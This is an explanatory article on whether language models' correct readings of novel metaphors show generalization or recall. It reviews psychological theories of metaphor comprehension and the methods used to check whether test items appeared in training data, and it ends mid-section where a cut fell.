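# Can understanding of new metaphors show that a language model generalizes rather than recalls its training data?

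## What is the test supposed to show?

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, explain metaphors fluently, and some researchers have tried to use that skill to find out whether the models can handle anything their training text did not contain. They give a model a metaphor that cannot have been in that text and check whether its explanation is right.

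"Life is a journey" is a conventional metaphor, meaning that speakers already know its figurative sense, and explanations of it are common in school essays and greeting cards. "A cemetery is a sad theatre" is a novel metaphor, at least for English speakers, because it has no established sense and a reader has to work it out. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) adapted this sentence from Serbian poetry and gave it to GPT-4, then the state of the art. GPT-4 described a cemetery as a "melancholic stage where the final acts of life are commemorated".

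That is a good explanation. GPT-4 could surely have explained "life is a journey" equally well, but that would show almost nothing about whether it generalizes, because a model could do the same by repeating one of the many existing explanations. The cemetery metaphor seems more informative, since it is hard to see where a stored explanation would have come from.

The reasoning is older than language models. Turner (1991), in *Reading Minds*, applied it to people: having heard a saying before cannot explain how anyone understands "Cunning is the dwarf of wisdom" or "Brevity is the soul of lingerie" the first time. (Turner's text is now partly on the web, so neither saying would be a safe test item for a current model.)

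### The parts of a metaphor, and why aptness matters

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, as another, the source. In "my lawyer is a shark", the lawyer is the target and the shark is the source. Many psychologists, including Pissani and de Almeida (2026) in *Metaphors in context and in isolation*, call these the "topic" and the "vehicle". A simile makes the comparison explicit with "like" or "as", so "roads are snakes" becomes "roads are like snakes".

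Aptness is how well a metaphor's source captures something important about its target. It differs from familiarity, which is how often someone has met the expression. "My lawyer is a teaspoon" is unfamiliar but not apt, so nobody could confidently mark an explanation of it right or wrong. Ichien and colleagues therefore want test items that are both novel and apt.

Metaphors that are both unfamiliar and apt are scarce. In *Figurative Archive*, a collection of metaphors rated by people, the ratings for familiarity and aptness had a correlation of 0.92 for everyday metaphors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Ichien and colleagues add that the metaphors psychologists invent for experiments tend not to be very apt.

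Earlier studies of Alzheimer's disease found that patients coped with familiar metaphors but had more trouble with novel ones, which seemed to show that their memory was intact but their ability to compute new meanings was damaged. *The importance of being apt*, a later study of such patients, found that aptness mattered more than familiarity for metaphors that required working out how target and source relate. A low score on new metaphors, from a patient or a model, may therefore have little to do with their novelty.

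### How a model learns from text

Chang and Bergen (2023) describe the usual training procedure in *Language Model Behavior*. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous"). At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability in future. After a very large number of such steps, developers usually fine-tune the model, for instance on examples of good answers or on human preferences between answers.

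Training a model to predict the next word rewards both recall and generalization. If the text reads "life is a" and the next word is "journey", the model can improve its prediction by storing the phrase or by learning something general about how people talk about lives.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a model. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, give the standard formula:

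surprisal(word) = −log p(word | the words before it)

Surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of a word's probability, is about 0.7 for a word with probability 1/2, 6.9 for one with probability 1/1,000, and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million word. High surprisal may not mean that a metaphor is new to the model, because a rare word tends to be surprising wherever it appears. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) found that word frequency predicted people's novelty ratings better than surprisal did.

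### Memorization and generalization

A language model relies on memorization when it interprets a metaphor correctly only because its training data included the same expression or an explanation of it. It generalizes when it correctly interprets metaphors that differ from the training data in some stated respect.

We can't tell from a model's output whether the model recalled its training data or generalized from it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with arithmetic. Suppose the training text contains the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later gives the answer may have stored the digits or done the multiplication.

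They propose to separate the two by counting bits. Let X be the training data, Θ̂ the trained model, and Θ a reference model that captures the general regularities of such data. H stands for the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Then

unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Memorization is how much better the trained model predicts the data than general regularities alone would allow. If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 20, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of the sentence.

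This definition is sensible, but it does not carry over directly to metaphors. The stock explanation of "life is a journey" is so common that any good reference model would predict it too. The measure would therefore show hardly any unintended memorization and count the explanation as generalization, although for the metaphor test it is the clearest case of recall.

Morris and colleagues give a more directly useful estimate, that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure, which comes from fairly small models, also holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly two thousand times as much. So a model hasn't necessarily memorized a sentence just because it was in the training data. A sentence that appeared once probably had little effect on it,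 though it could easily have memorized a phrase that appeared in thousands of documents.

AI systems can go beyond their training data. In November 2026, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held, roughly, that a reasonably short path of edges always connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof comes with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. Nobody had found a disproof before, so the training data can't have contained one. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

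The open question is whether a given success comes from generalization or recall. A system that can find a new proof can still recite a memorized explanation of a familiar metaphor, and its answer looks the same whether it recalled the explanation or worked it out.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case for the test is short:

1. The expression was not in the model's training data.
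2. Stored text alone could not have supplied a correct reading.
3. The model gives a correct reading.
4. So the model generalized.

**Premise 1** requires evidence about the training data, but the developers of the leading models rarely publish their data, so researchers rely on dates, web searches and questions to the model itself. The data may be contaminated, meaning that they contain test items, their answers or close variants. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data are public, for "semantic duplicates", texts that match a test item in content but not in wording. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces and for every problem in another, MBPP. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates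 they found.

Those are programming problems, and metaphors may behave differently, but it is easy to construct an equivalent example. "The graveyard is a playhouse of grief" and "A cemetery is a sad theatre" share no content words, so a search for one exact sentence would miss the other, even though the same explanation would fit both.

The argument depends mostly on **premise 2**, which can be false even when premise 1 is true. Ichien and colleagues also used an existing set of items in which the model picks the better of two paraphrases. For "The clothing has the smell of a crowded gym", the choice is between clothing that smells pleasant and clothing that smells awful. Even if nobody had ever written that sentence before, a model could choose correctly just by associating crowded gyms with bad smells. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of metaphor interpretation across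 several datasets and tasks, summarizes this worry in its subtitle, "When Surface Features Matter More than Deep Understanding". To support premise 2, an experimenter has to show that such shortcuts fail on the test items.

Practice with a type of item is another such route. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and on the unpractised half, but did not change on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. They call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain extends only to new items built the same way. The detective puzzles are a weak control, though, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them. A model that has practised on one set of metaphor questions might likewise do well on new ones because of such practice.

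**Premise 3** needs a standard of correctness, but poetic metaphors have no agreed set of correct interpretations. Ichien and colleagues had three students score each interpretation from 0 to 2 without telling them that a machine had written some of them. The students gave full marks to interpretations that used properties of the source to describe the target aptly. This method is reasonable, but it measures only whether an interpretation is good, not how the model arrived at it.

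If all three premises hold, something follows, but "the model generalized" is still incomplete. Generalized from what to what?

### Four things that can be new

The most thorough attempt to bring order to this question is a review of more than 400 papers by Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (NLP is natural language processing). In their formal terms, test data are out-of-distribution when

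p(x<sub>test</sub>, y<sub>test</sub>) ≠ p(x<sub>train</sub>, y<sub>train</sub>)

where x stands for inputs and y for the correct outputs. A new metaphor is usually meant to be a case of what they call covariate shift: the inputs change, while the right answer to any given input stays the same.

The inequality alone is easy to satisfy, because almost any two collections of text differ somehow. Hupkes and colleagues therefore add a variable, τ, for the property that divides the training items from the test items, such as sentence length or date of writing. "Out-of-distribution" has no definite meaning until someone specifies τ. For metaphors there are at least four candidates for τ, and whether the cemetery example counts as out-of-distribution depends on which one is used.

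The wording of the English sentence "A cemetery is a sad theatre" was plausibly new to GPT-4 in early 2023. It is less likely to be new to later models, because Ichien and colleagues printed it in their paper with GPT-4's explanation, and those models may have trained on both. Replacing "cemetery" with "graveyard" and "theatre" with "playhouse" would make the wording new again but change little else.

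The metaphor's pairing of source and target may not be new. Someone has quite possibly described a burial place as a theatre before, in whatever words, since funerals have an audience and a script. To find out, a search would have to look for the two ideas together, which is much harder than looking for a string of words.

A *conceptual mapping* is a standing link between two domains, such as time and money, that many different expressions draw on. In *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, Lakoff (1993) gives the example of love as a journey, in which the lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, and their common goals to destinations. The song lyric "We're driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love" is new wording, but English speakers understand it at once because they already have the mapping.

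The cemetery seems to be a similar case. English speakers have long talked about life as a play, with entrances, exits and a final curtain, and GPT-4's phrase about the "final acts of life" draws on that tradition. The mapping was old even if the wording and the pairing were both new. Lakoff held that all novel metaphors extend conventional mappings, except for "image metaphors", which lay one mental picture over another. Other theorists of human comprehension disagree. But if Lakoff is even mostly right, a model that reads a new metaphor correctly has usually applied an old mapping to a new case, which is real generalization but of a narrower kind than the phrase "novel metaphor" suggests.

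Explaining what a figure of speech means is a standard school exercise, and thousands of study guides do it, so the task was also familiar. Asking who the stagehands are in the sad theatre, or what would count as an encore there, would be less familiar.

By this count, "A cemetery is a sad theatre" was probably out-of-distribution for GPT-4 in its wording and perhaps in its pairing of a cemetery with a theatre, but probably not in the mapping or the task.

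The four respects fit Hupkes and colleagues' list only loosely. They distinguish six types of generalization: compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, and robustness to accidental patterns in the training data. A new pairing resembles the compositional type, in which a model recombines familiar elements, and a new task falls under generalization across tasks, but a new conceptual mapping has no obvious place on the list.

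Another of their categories, "assumed shift," fits the metaphor test well. It applies when researchers assume that test and training data differ without verifying it, sometimes because they have no access to the training data. Ichien and colleagues ran several indirect checks, but they could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so part of the shift remains an assumption.

Researchers can be more exact when they control some of the training. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) studied how well RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, detects whether a verb is metaphorical. They kept every instance of certain verbs out of the fine-tuning data. The model did best on verbs that were in that data, but still performed well on the others. Here τ is explicit, because a verb either appears in the fine-tuning data or does not. RoBERTa's original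 training would already have included ordinary English verbs, so the result concerns only verbs that were new to the fine-tuning stage.

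## How do people understand a metaphor they have never met?

People usually understand "a cemetery is a sad theatre" the first time they meet it, even though they have no stored explanation of it. Psychologists disagree about how. Researchers who give new metaphors to a language model may hope to learn whether it can reason by analogy, that is, find the same pattern of relations in two very different things. The disagreement matters for these tests because a correct interpretation is evidence of analogical reasoning only if the metaphor can't be understood without it.

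### Matching features

According to the oldest account, which goes back at least to Aristotle, a metaphor is a comparison. To understand "dew is a veil", a reader looks for properties that dew and veils share. Both cover things, so the reader takes the sentence to mean that dew covers things.

But dew and veils have many other properties in common. Both are inanimate and silent, as Bowdle and Gentner (2005) point out in *The Career of Metaphor*, yet nobody takes "dew is a veil" to be about silence. Shared properties alone therefore don't explain how people pick out the relevant one. They also don't explain why the order matters. If dew shares a property with veils, then veils share it with dew, so "a veil is dew" should work just as well, but it sounds like nonsense.

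In 1979 the psychologist Andrew Ortony addressed both difficulties by proposing that a shared property counts only if it is much more salient in the source than in the target. Covering counts because it is the first thing most people think of about a veil but an afterthought about dew, while silence doesn't count because it isn't salient in either. If the metaphor is reversed, no property counts, because nothing they share is more salient in dew than in veils.

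The repair doesn't help with metaphors that tell people something new. Someone who doesn't know Peter can learn something about him from "Peter is like a shark", an example from *A Tale of Two Tropes* (Haught, 2013), without already having a list of his properties to match against. The match can also be inexact. "Men are wolves" can mean that both are predatory, but wolves eat their prey, while men mostly prey on others in different ways.

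Some metaphors, though, can be understood just by matching features. To understand "The sun is a tangerine", a reader needs to notice little more than that both are round and orange.

### Putting the target in a category

In 1990 Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar proposed that people understand a metaphor by assigning the thing it describes to a category, rather than by comparing two things. On their account, "my job is a jail" has the same form as "a whale is a mammal" because both put something in a category. "Jail" can mean both a building for prisoners and the class of unpleasant, confining situations, of which jails are the best-known example. Haught compares this "dual reference" to the way people use "Kleenex" both for one brand and for tissues in general.

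If the reader already associates that wider class with the word, they retrieve the class to understand the metaphor. If not, they have to construct it on the spot. Either way, the reader then attributes the properties of the class to the job. This explains how a metaphor can convey new information and why it can't be reversed, just as "a whale is a mammal" can't be reversed to "a mammal is a whale".

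The difficulty is in saying which category the reader constructs. In Bowdle and Gentner's example, "a child is a snowflake" suggests that every child is unique, whereas "youth is a snowflake" suggests that youth doesn't last. Both sentences use the word "snowflake", so the word can't have produced the right category by itself.

Glucksberg and colleagues revised the account in 1997 to give the target a role. The source suggests several categories, and the target determines which kinds of property are relevant. Roads vary in shape and lawyers vary in character, so "some roads are snakes" is about winding and "some lawyers are snakes" is about deviousness. Bowdle and Gentner object that this requires too much mental work. Snowflakes are also delicate, white and wintry, and they fall gently and pile up until they change the landscape. A reader would have to generate all those categories, keep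 them in mind while examining the target, and then suppress all but the one that fits.

This objection depends on how much a person can hold in mind, so it applies less to a computer, which can evaluate thousands of associations at once.

### Lining up relations

Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory returns to comparison but treats metaphor as a kind of analogy. On this view, a system of relations has to match (who does what to whom, what leads to what), but the things in those relations may be quite unlike each other.

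Bowdle and Gentner work through "Socrates was a midwife". In simplified form, a reader might know this about the source and the target:

- Midwife: *helps*(midwife, *produces*(mother, child)); *develops gradually inside*(child, mother)
- Socrates: *helps*(Socrates, *produces*(student, idea))

A computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, carries out the comparison in stages. It first pairs every relation in one description with any identical relation in the other, so *helps* goes with *helps* and *produces* with *produces*. With longer descriptions, this usually leaves some items with several partners.

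The program then sorts these pairs into consistent clusters. Each item may have only one partner (one-to-one mapping), and if two relations match, the things they relate must also match, in the same roles (parallel connectivity). The program therefore matches the midwife with Socrates, the mother with the student, and the child with the idea. The child and the idea match because each is the thing produced, even though they don't resemble each other.

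Next the program merges clusters, starting with the largest and adding any that don't contradict it. It ranks deep, interconnected structures above collections of separate matches, a criterion called systematicity. Systematicity is the theory's solution to the selection problem in feature matching. For example, Socrates and midwives both breathe air, but the program discards that fact because it connects to nothing else in the structure.

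The last step, projection, is the only one with a direction, from source to target. The program finds anything in the source that connects to the shared structure but has no counterpart in the target, and adds it to the target. Here that is the child's gradual development inside the mother. The metaphor therefore gains a meaning that the description of Socrates didn't contain, that he helped his students bring out ideas already growing in them rather than putting ideas into them.

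Alignment also explains the snowflake metaphors. People know that each child is special and that youth is temporary, so they match children with the uniqueness of each snowflake and youth with how quickly it melts.

The example matches neatly partly because whoever wrote the two descriptions used the word "produces" in both. Mothers give birth and students come to realize things, and someone has to notice that these are the same relation at a more abstract level. Bowdle and Gentner call this step rerepresentation. Much of what we would ordinarily call understanding the metaphor seems to happen in this step, before the matching rules contribute much.

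Some evidence suggests that direction matters only late in the process of understanding a metaphor. Bowdle and Gentner cite experiments by Phillip Wolff and Gentner in which people accepted reversed metaphors as meaningful when they had less than 1.2 seconds to respond, but not when they had time to finish interpreting them. This fits poorly with the categorization account, in which source and target have different roles from the start.

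### The career of metaphor

Bowdle and Gentner propose that both accounts are right, but at different stages of a metaphor's use. When listeners first hear "an obsession is a tumor", they compare obsessions with actual tumors. If they later hear "doubt is a tumor" and "a grudge is a tumor", and each comparison brings out the same structure, they come to associate that structure with the word. "Tumor" then gains a second, more abstract meaning, roughly anything harmful that grows inside you, and listeners can place new targets directly in that category. The word "roadblock" has already changed in this way. It presumably once meant only a barrier across a road, and it now also means any obstacle to a goal.

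So new metaphors are comparisons and conventional ones are usually categorizations. (Bowdle and Gentner think that categorizing also involves alignment, but with a sparse abstract category in place of a detailed concept, which makes it quicker.)

This theory treats conventionality as a property of the source word, not of the whole sentence. A reader may never have met the pairing in "Ritual is a prison", but "prison" has long had a figurative sense. Bowdle and Gentner looked up the source words of their items in a dictionary and found both a literal and a relevant figurative definition for 88% of the conventional ones and 25% of the new ones. A metaphor can thus be new in its wording and its pairing while its source word has a figurative meaning that a person could look up in a dictionary and a model could have learned from dictionaries in its training data. Even "theatre" has such a sense,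 as in "theatre of war".

Their experiments rely on the difference between metaphors and similes. "X is a Y" has the grammar of a categorization, while "X is like a Y" has the grammar of a comparison. They reason that people should therefore prefer the form that matches the process they are using.

In the first experiment, 16 students saw 32 figurative statements, each written as both a simile and a metaphor. Half used new source words ("a mind is a kitchen") and half used conventional ones ("a soldier is a pawn"). The students rated which form was more natural on a scale from 1 (simile) to 10 (metaphor). New items averaged 2.81 and conventional items 4.35. The difference is in the predicted direction, but even the conventional items averaged on the simile side of the scale. Plain categorizations such as "pepper is a spice" scored 8.99.

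In the second experiment, thirty-two students pressed a key as soon as they understood a statement and then typed what it meant. They understood new items about 370 milliseconds faster as similes than as metaphors, and conventional items about 190 milliseconds faster as metaphors than as similes. This reversal is the best evidence for the theory, because familiarity alone would make conventional items faster in both forms. However, the advantage of conventional metaphors over similes is shaky. Psychologists usually test whether an effect would hold for other people and for other sentences, and this one passed only the test for people.

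The typed interpretations gave weaker support. Some described both things ("both obsessions and tumors grow inside you"), which Bowdle and Gentner take as a sign of comparison. These made up 33% of interpretations for new items and 24% for conventional ones. They were about as common for conventional metaphors as for conventional similes, which the theory had not predicted.

Comparing new items with old ones cannot show that repeated comparison *causes* the change, so the third experiment tested whether it could produce the change within one session. Forty-eight students first worked through sets of three similes. For example, a student might read one simile that likened an acrobat to a butterfly and another that did the same for a figure skater, then make up a third butterfly simile with a similar meaning. Other source words appeared in literal comparisons, such as "a moth is like a butterfly",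 or did not appear at all. After a 20-minute filler task, the students rated whether they preferred a new statement as a simile ("a ballerina is like a butterfly") or as a metaphor ("a ballerina is a butterfly").

Source words that the students had not seen before scored 3.52. Words they had seen in literal comparisons scored 3.62, which was no reliable change, while words they had seen in figurative similes scored 3.87. Reading three similes with "like" therefore moved the students away from "like", but only slightly. Conventional items scored about 6.1 in the same test, so the shift was roughly an eighth of the distance from 3.52 to that score. The overall effect of prior exposure was reliable across people but not across sentences, although the difference between 3.87 and 3.52 was reliable across both.

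The experiment also measured which wording people preferred, not how they understood it. The students may simply have found the ballerina metaphor more apt after seeing what butterflies have in common with acrobats and skaters, and Bowdle and Gentner did not measure aptness. Still, a few examples can evidently change how people treat a source word within about half an hour. If one prompt tests a model with several metaphors built on the same source, only the first is likely to be fully new.

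### Novelty or aptness?

The new metaphors in these experiments were also less apt than the conventional ones. Bowdle and Gentner had another 32 students rate aptness from 1 to 10, and the new metaphors averaged 4.18 and the conventional ones 6.54. Perhaps people prefer to say that a mind is *like* a kitchen because the metaphor isn't very good and "like" makes a weaker claim.

Bowdle and Gentner tested this explanation in three ways. Among the new items, aptness did not predict how much faster the simile was (the correlation was −0.13). They also compared the five most apt new items with the five least apt conventional ones, which had similar ratings, and still found the crossover. Both checks used few items, 16 in the first and five per group in the second, so they could easily have missed an effect of aptness. The third result is stronger evidence, although it comes from the same 16 new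 items. If people chose similes because the metaphors were poor, their preference for similes should have been weaker for the more apt new items. Instead, the more apt a new item was, the more strongly people preferred it as a simile (a correlation of −0.65 between aptness and preference for the metaphor).

*Roosters, robins, and alarm clocks* (Jones and Estes, 2006) tested conventionality and aptness against each other. Aptness predicted whether people preferred the metaphor to the simile, how quickly and easily they understood it, and how far they treated the target as a member of the source's category. Conventionality did not reliably predict any of these. *Processing metaphor* (Dulcinati, Mazzarella and colleagues) later controlled for aptness and also found no clear effect of conventionality on which form people preferred.

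That apparent advantage for aptness is partly a matter of definition. Haught describes apt metaphors as those that people easily understand, even out of context. By that definition, aptness would almost have to predict ease of understanding. Even if the definition leaves out ease, people may rate a metaphor as apt because they understood it easily. Ratings of aptness and familiarity are also strongly correlated in large collections of everyday metaphors, so studies can't easily separate the two using ratings alone.

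Glucksberg and Haught (2006), in *Can Florida Become Like the Next Florida?*, took a better approach by changing the metaphors. They noticed that some new figures of speech work as metaphors but not as similes. After the accounting scandal at Enron, people could say "WorldCom will be the next Enron", but "WorldCom will be like the next Enron" is odd, because there is no literal "next Enron" for it to be like. They made more of these cases by adding an adjective that fits only the target to Bowdle and Gentner's new metaphors. For example, they changed "a fisherman is a spider" to "a fisherman is a commercial spider". No literal spider is commercial, so the reader has nothing to compare the fisherman with.

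Sixteen students read the items and said aloud what they meant. With the original wording, they were faster on similes, as Bowdle and Gentner had found. With the adjective added, they were faster on metaphors. Haught repeated the test with 32 familiar metaphors, changing "some lawyers are sharks" to "some lawyers are well-paid sharks", for example, and asked 24 students to decide as quickly as they could whether each sentence made sense. They were again faster on metaphors than on similes. When the adjective fit the source ("razor-toothed sharks") or fit both ("old sharks"), there was no reliable difference in speed between the two forms.

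| Type of item | Study | As a simile (ms) | As a metaphor (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ("a fisherman is a spider") | Bowdle and Gentner | 2,871 | 3,245 |
| Conventional ("a soldier is a pawn") | Bowdle and Gentner | 2,257 | 2,063 |
| New, same items | Glucksberg and Haught | 3,318 | 3,786 |
| New, with an adjective that fits only the target ("a commercial spider") | Glucksberg and Haught | 5,171 | 4,535 |
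| Familiar, with an adjective that fits only the target ("well-paid sharks") | Haught | 2,243 | 1,946 |

The tasks differed, so only comparisons within a row, or between rows of the same study, mean much.

Haught's example of lawyers as "well-paid sharks" is weaker evidence against the career of metaphor theory than it seems. For Bowdle and Gentner, a metaphor is new only if its source word is new, and "shark" already has an established figurative sense. They would therefore expect people to categorize lawyers as sharks, and could say that "well-paid" merely rules out the literal meaning. Haught would reply that "well-paid shark" is a new source, because nobody has heard the phrase before. Both descriptions are fair, so whether the example counts against the theory depends on how one defines "new".

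The "commercial spider" result is harder to explain away, because "spider" did not already have such a sense. But adding the adjective slowed people by about 750 milliseconds on the metaphors and about 1,850 on the similes, so the metaphors ended up faster only because the similes slowed more. This is good evidence against the claim that people *must* understand every new metaphor as a comparison with the literal source. It is weaker evidence that people normally understand new metaphors by categorizing, since they rarely meet metaphors like "commercial spider".

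Haught also found that a metaphor and its simile form can differ in meaning. Students rated how well interpretations fitted 24 metaphors, such as "some lawyers are sharks", and their simile forms. Interpretations that used a property of the source ("vicious") fitted both forms about equally. Interpretations that used a property that emerges only from combining source and target ("greedy") fitted the metaphors slightly better than the similes, at 3.48 against 3.25 on a scale from 0 to 6. So turning a test's metaphors into similes, or mixing the two forms, may slightly change the correct answers as well as the difficulty.

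An added adjective can also help in a way unrelated to these theories. "Commercial" and "well-paid" are words normally used about the target, so they hint at the metaphor's meaning. "Sad" does the same in "A cemetery is a sad theatre". Sadness belongs more naturally to cemeteries than to theatres, so a reader who relied on "sad" alone would already be partway to a passable interpretation.

### Help from older metaphors

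All these theories treat each metaphor on its own, but readers already know many others. Thibodeau and Durgin (2007), in *Productive figurative communication*, found that people understand a new metaphor more easily if they have just read conventional metaphors that are conceptually related to it. That fits Lakoff's view that new metaphors often extend a conceptual mapping people already have.

The finding shows that even people don't always understand a new metaphor from scratch. But they may not always use such mappings. Readers who have just seen several related expressions have had a strong hint, and they might not think of the mapping, or need it, when the new metaphor appears alone.

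Recordings of brain activity don't settle the matter either. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, electrodes on the scalp register a negative voltage, the N400, which tends to be larger when the word is harder to fit into its context. Unfamiliar metaphors generally produce a larger N400 than conventional ones. Both accounts are consistent with this, since aligning two unlike concepts and inventing a category are presumably both hard. The size of the response indicates difficulty, which can have many causes, including a metaphor that isn't apt.

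### What a correct reading requires

No single theory covers all of this. Glucksberg and Haught themselves conclude that neither comparison nor categorization explains every metaphor, and that the process depends on the metaphor. If they are right, the question "can it understand new metaphors?" is too coarse for either a person or a model.

To understand "the sun is a tangerine", a reader needs two features that the sun and a tangerine share. "Ritual is a prison" requires a figurative sense of "prison" that is in the dictionary, and a little judgment about how it applies to ritual. A reader of "a rumor is a mushroom", another of Bowdle and Gentner's new items, might align two processes of rapid growth, but might just as well count rumours among things that spring up overnight. Fully understanding "Socrates was a midwife" does seem to require relations. Somebody who answers that Socrates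 helped people has understood part of it, and a lenient marker might give that answer full marks.

If people can understand many simple new metaphors without analogy, a language model's success with the same metaphors is no evidence that it reasons by analogy. The psychologist Walter Kintsch's word-vector model of metaphor, from 2000, already used stored associations between words. A language model also need not use any of the processes that psychologists have proposed for people.

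Someone who has never thought of rumours as mushrooms, and understands the metaphor by constructing a category that includes both, has gone beyond anything they had stored. A model that did something equivalent would also have generalized rather than merely recalled, though this is a more modest claim than saying it can draw analogies.

Evidence of analogy would have to come from the last step of structure mapping, where the reader uses knowledge of the source to infer something about the target that nobody had stated. For example, a reader told that a teacher is a midwife may infer that the idea is already growing inside the student. This metaphor would be useless as a test item, however, because Socrates explains it himself in Plato's *Theaetetus*, and a language model might simply recall his explanation.

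## Can one show that a metaphor was absent from the training data?

The argument for the test depends on the model never having seen the metaphor in training. For the best-known models, only the developer can search the training data, so everyone else has to infer whether the metaphor was in it. Ichien and colleagues tried several checks on 55 metaphors taken from Serbian poetry and reported the result of each check.

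A literary expert picked the metaphors out of 65 Serbian poems from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The researchers merged similar ones and rewrote each in the form "X is Y", and two translators put the list into English. GPT-4's training data might therefore have contained a test item either as a line of Serbian verse or as an English sentence that someone else wrote independently.

### Publication after the cutoff

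A model's training cutoff is the date when its developer stopped collecting training text, so nothing first written after that date can be in the data. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021. The Serbian poems are too old for this to help, but Ichien and colleagues relied on the cutoff for two other sets of material. One was Fig-QA, the June 2022 collection of crowd-written metaphors that includes the crowded gym. The other was eight short English poems, six unpublished and two published since 2022. GPT-4 could not name the author or source of any of the eight.

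If the dates are right, this is probably the best evidence of new wording that an outsider can get for a closed model, but it doesn't hold for later models. Fig-QA has been online for more than four years, so current models may well have trained on it. A tester also needs the training cutoff of the exact version under test, since developers often continue training a model after its first release. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the model may look the metaphor up.

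New publications also contain a lot of old wording. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured what share of the seven-word sequences in scientific papers already occurred in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The average was 39.3% for papers that the Pile's creators had held out from the same period, and still 20.5% for papers from June 2023, about three years after the Pile's papers end. A metaphor is often shorter than seven words, so a metaphor in a new poem may easily be older than the poem. Ichien and colleagues think the metaphors in Fig-QA, too, are unlikely to be entirely original.

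### Searching the web for the exact phrase

Exact-phrase Google searches for the English translations of the 55 Serbian metaphors turned up matches from before 2022 for 19 of them (34.5%). "Love is radiance", for example, appears in a poem called "Love" by Miklos Zoltai that went online in March 2016. As far as anyone knows, Zoltai was not translating the Serbian poem, and it is not very surprising that two poets would arrive at the same three-word metaphor.

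A match shows that the words were online before the cutoff, but not that OpenAI collected that page or that the page explains the phrase. The absence of a match is harder to interpret, because Google doesn't index everything a developer might have, such as scanned books, paywalled articles and pages that are no longer online. A search for one exact translation also misses every other translation of the same line.

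Ichien and colleagues kept the 19 matched items and tested whether GPT-4's advantage over the students depended on a match. They found no sign that it did (p = 0.81), but the analysis counted GPT-4 as a single participant, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The students also scored higher on the matched items, perhaps because metaphors that several people think of independently are easier. If so, a model's better score on items with a web match would not by itself be evidence of memorization.

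### Asking the model

They also questioned GPT-4 in Serbian. When they gave it the list of 65 poems, it replied that it could analyse 14. For each of those 14, they gave it the title, author and text without the lines containing the metaphors, and asked it to fill the gaps. It restored none of the missing lines, but wrote substitutes in the poet's style and sometimes added that it did not have the poem.

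This is a completion probe, in which the tester supplies part of a text and checks whether the model can produce the rest. If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that passage or something close to it. The Serbian probe had weaknesses in both stages. The first stage relied on GPT-4's own account of what it knew, so nobody tested the other 51 poems. That account was not very reliable. When Ichien and colleagues asked about an earlier paper that discussed some of the metaphors, GPT-4 recognized and summarized the paper but then listed metaphors that were not in it.

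The second stage was a proper test, but failing it is little evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a statistical method to identify 713 texts that had been in a small model's training data. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest text, they would have needed more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the passage once. Larger models memorize more, but they too cannot recite most of their training data.

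The Serbian probe shows that GPT-4 could not recite the missing lines from those 14 poems. But a model might retain something of a commentary about a poem's meaning without retaining the verse.

Completion probes also reveal little about the English items themselves. A tester could give the model "A cemetery is a sad" and see whether it adds "theatre", but a model might get that one word by luck or good sense. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes a more graded test, which samples many continuations of a text's opening and measures how much they overlap with the real one. This test doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works on closed models, but a six-word sentence has hardly any continuation to compare.

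### Three probes on one benchmark

Different checks can give very different results for the same items. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) applied three checks to MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, are no longer current.

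First, they searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the top results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By that rule, 13.8% were contaminated.

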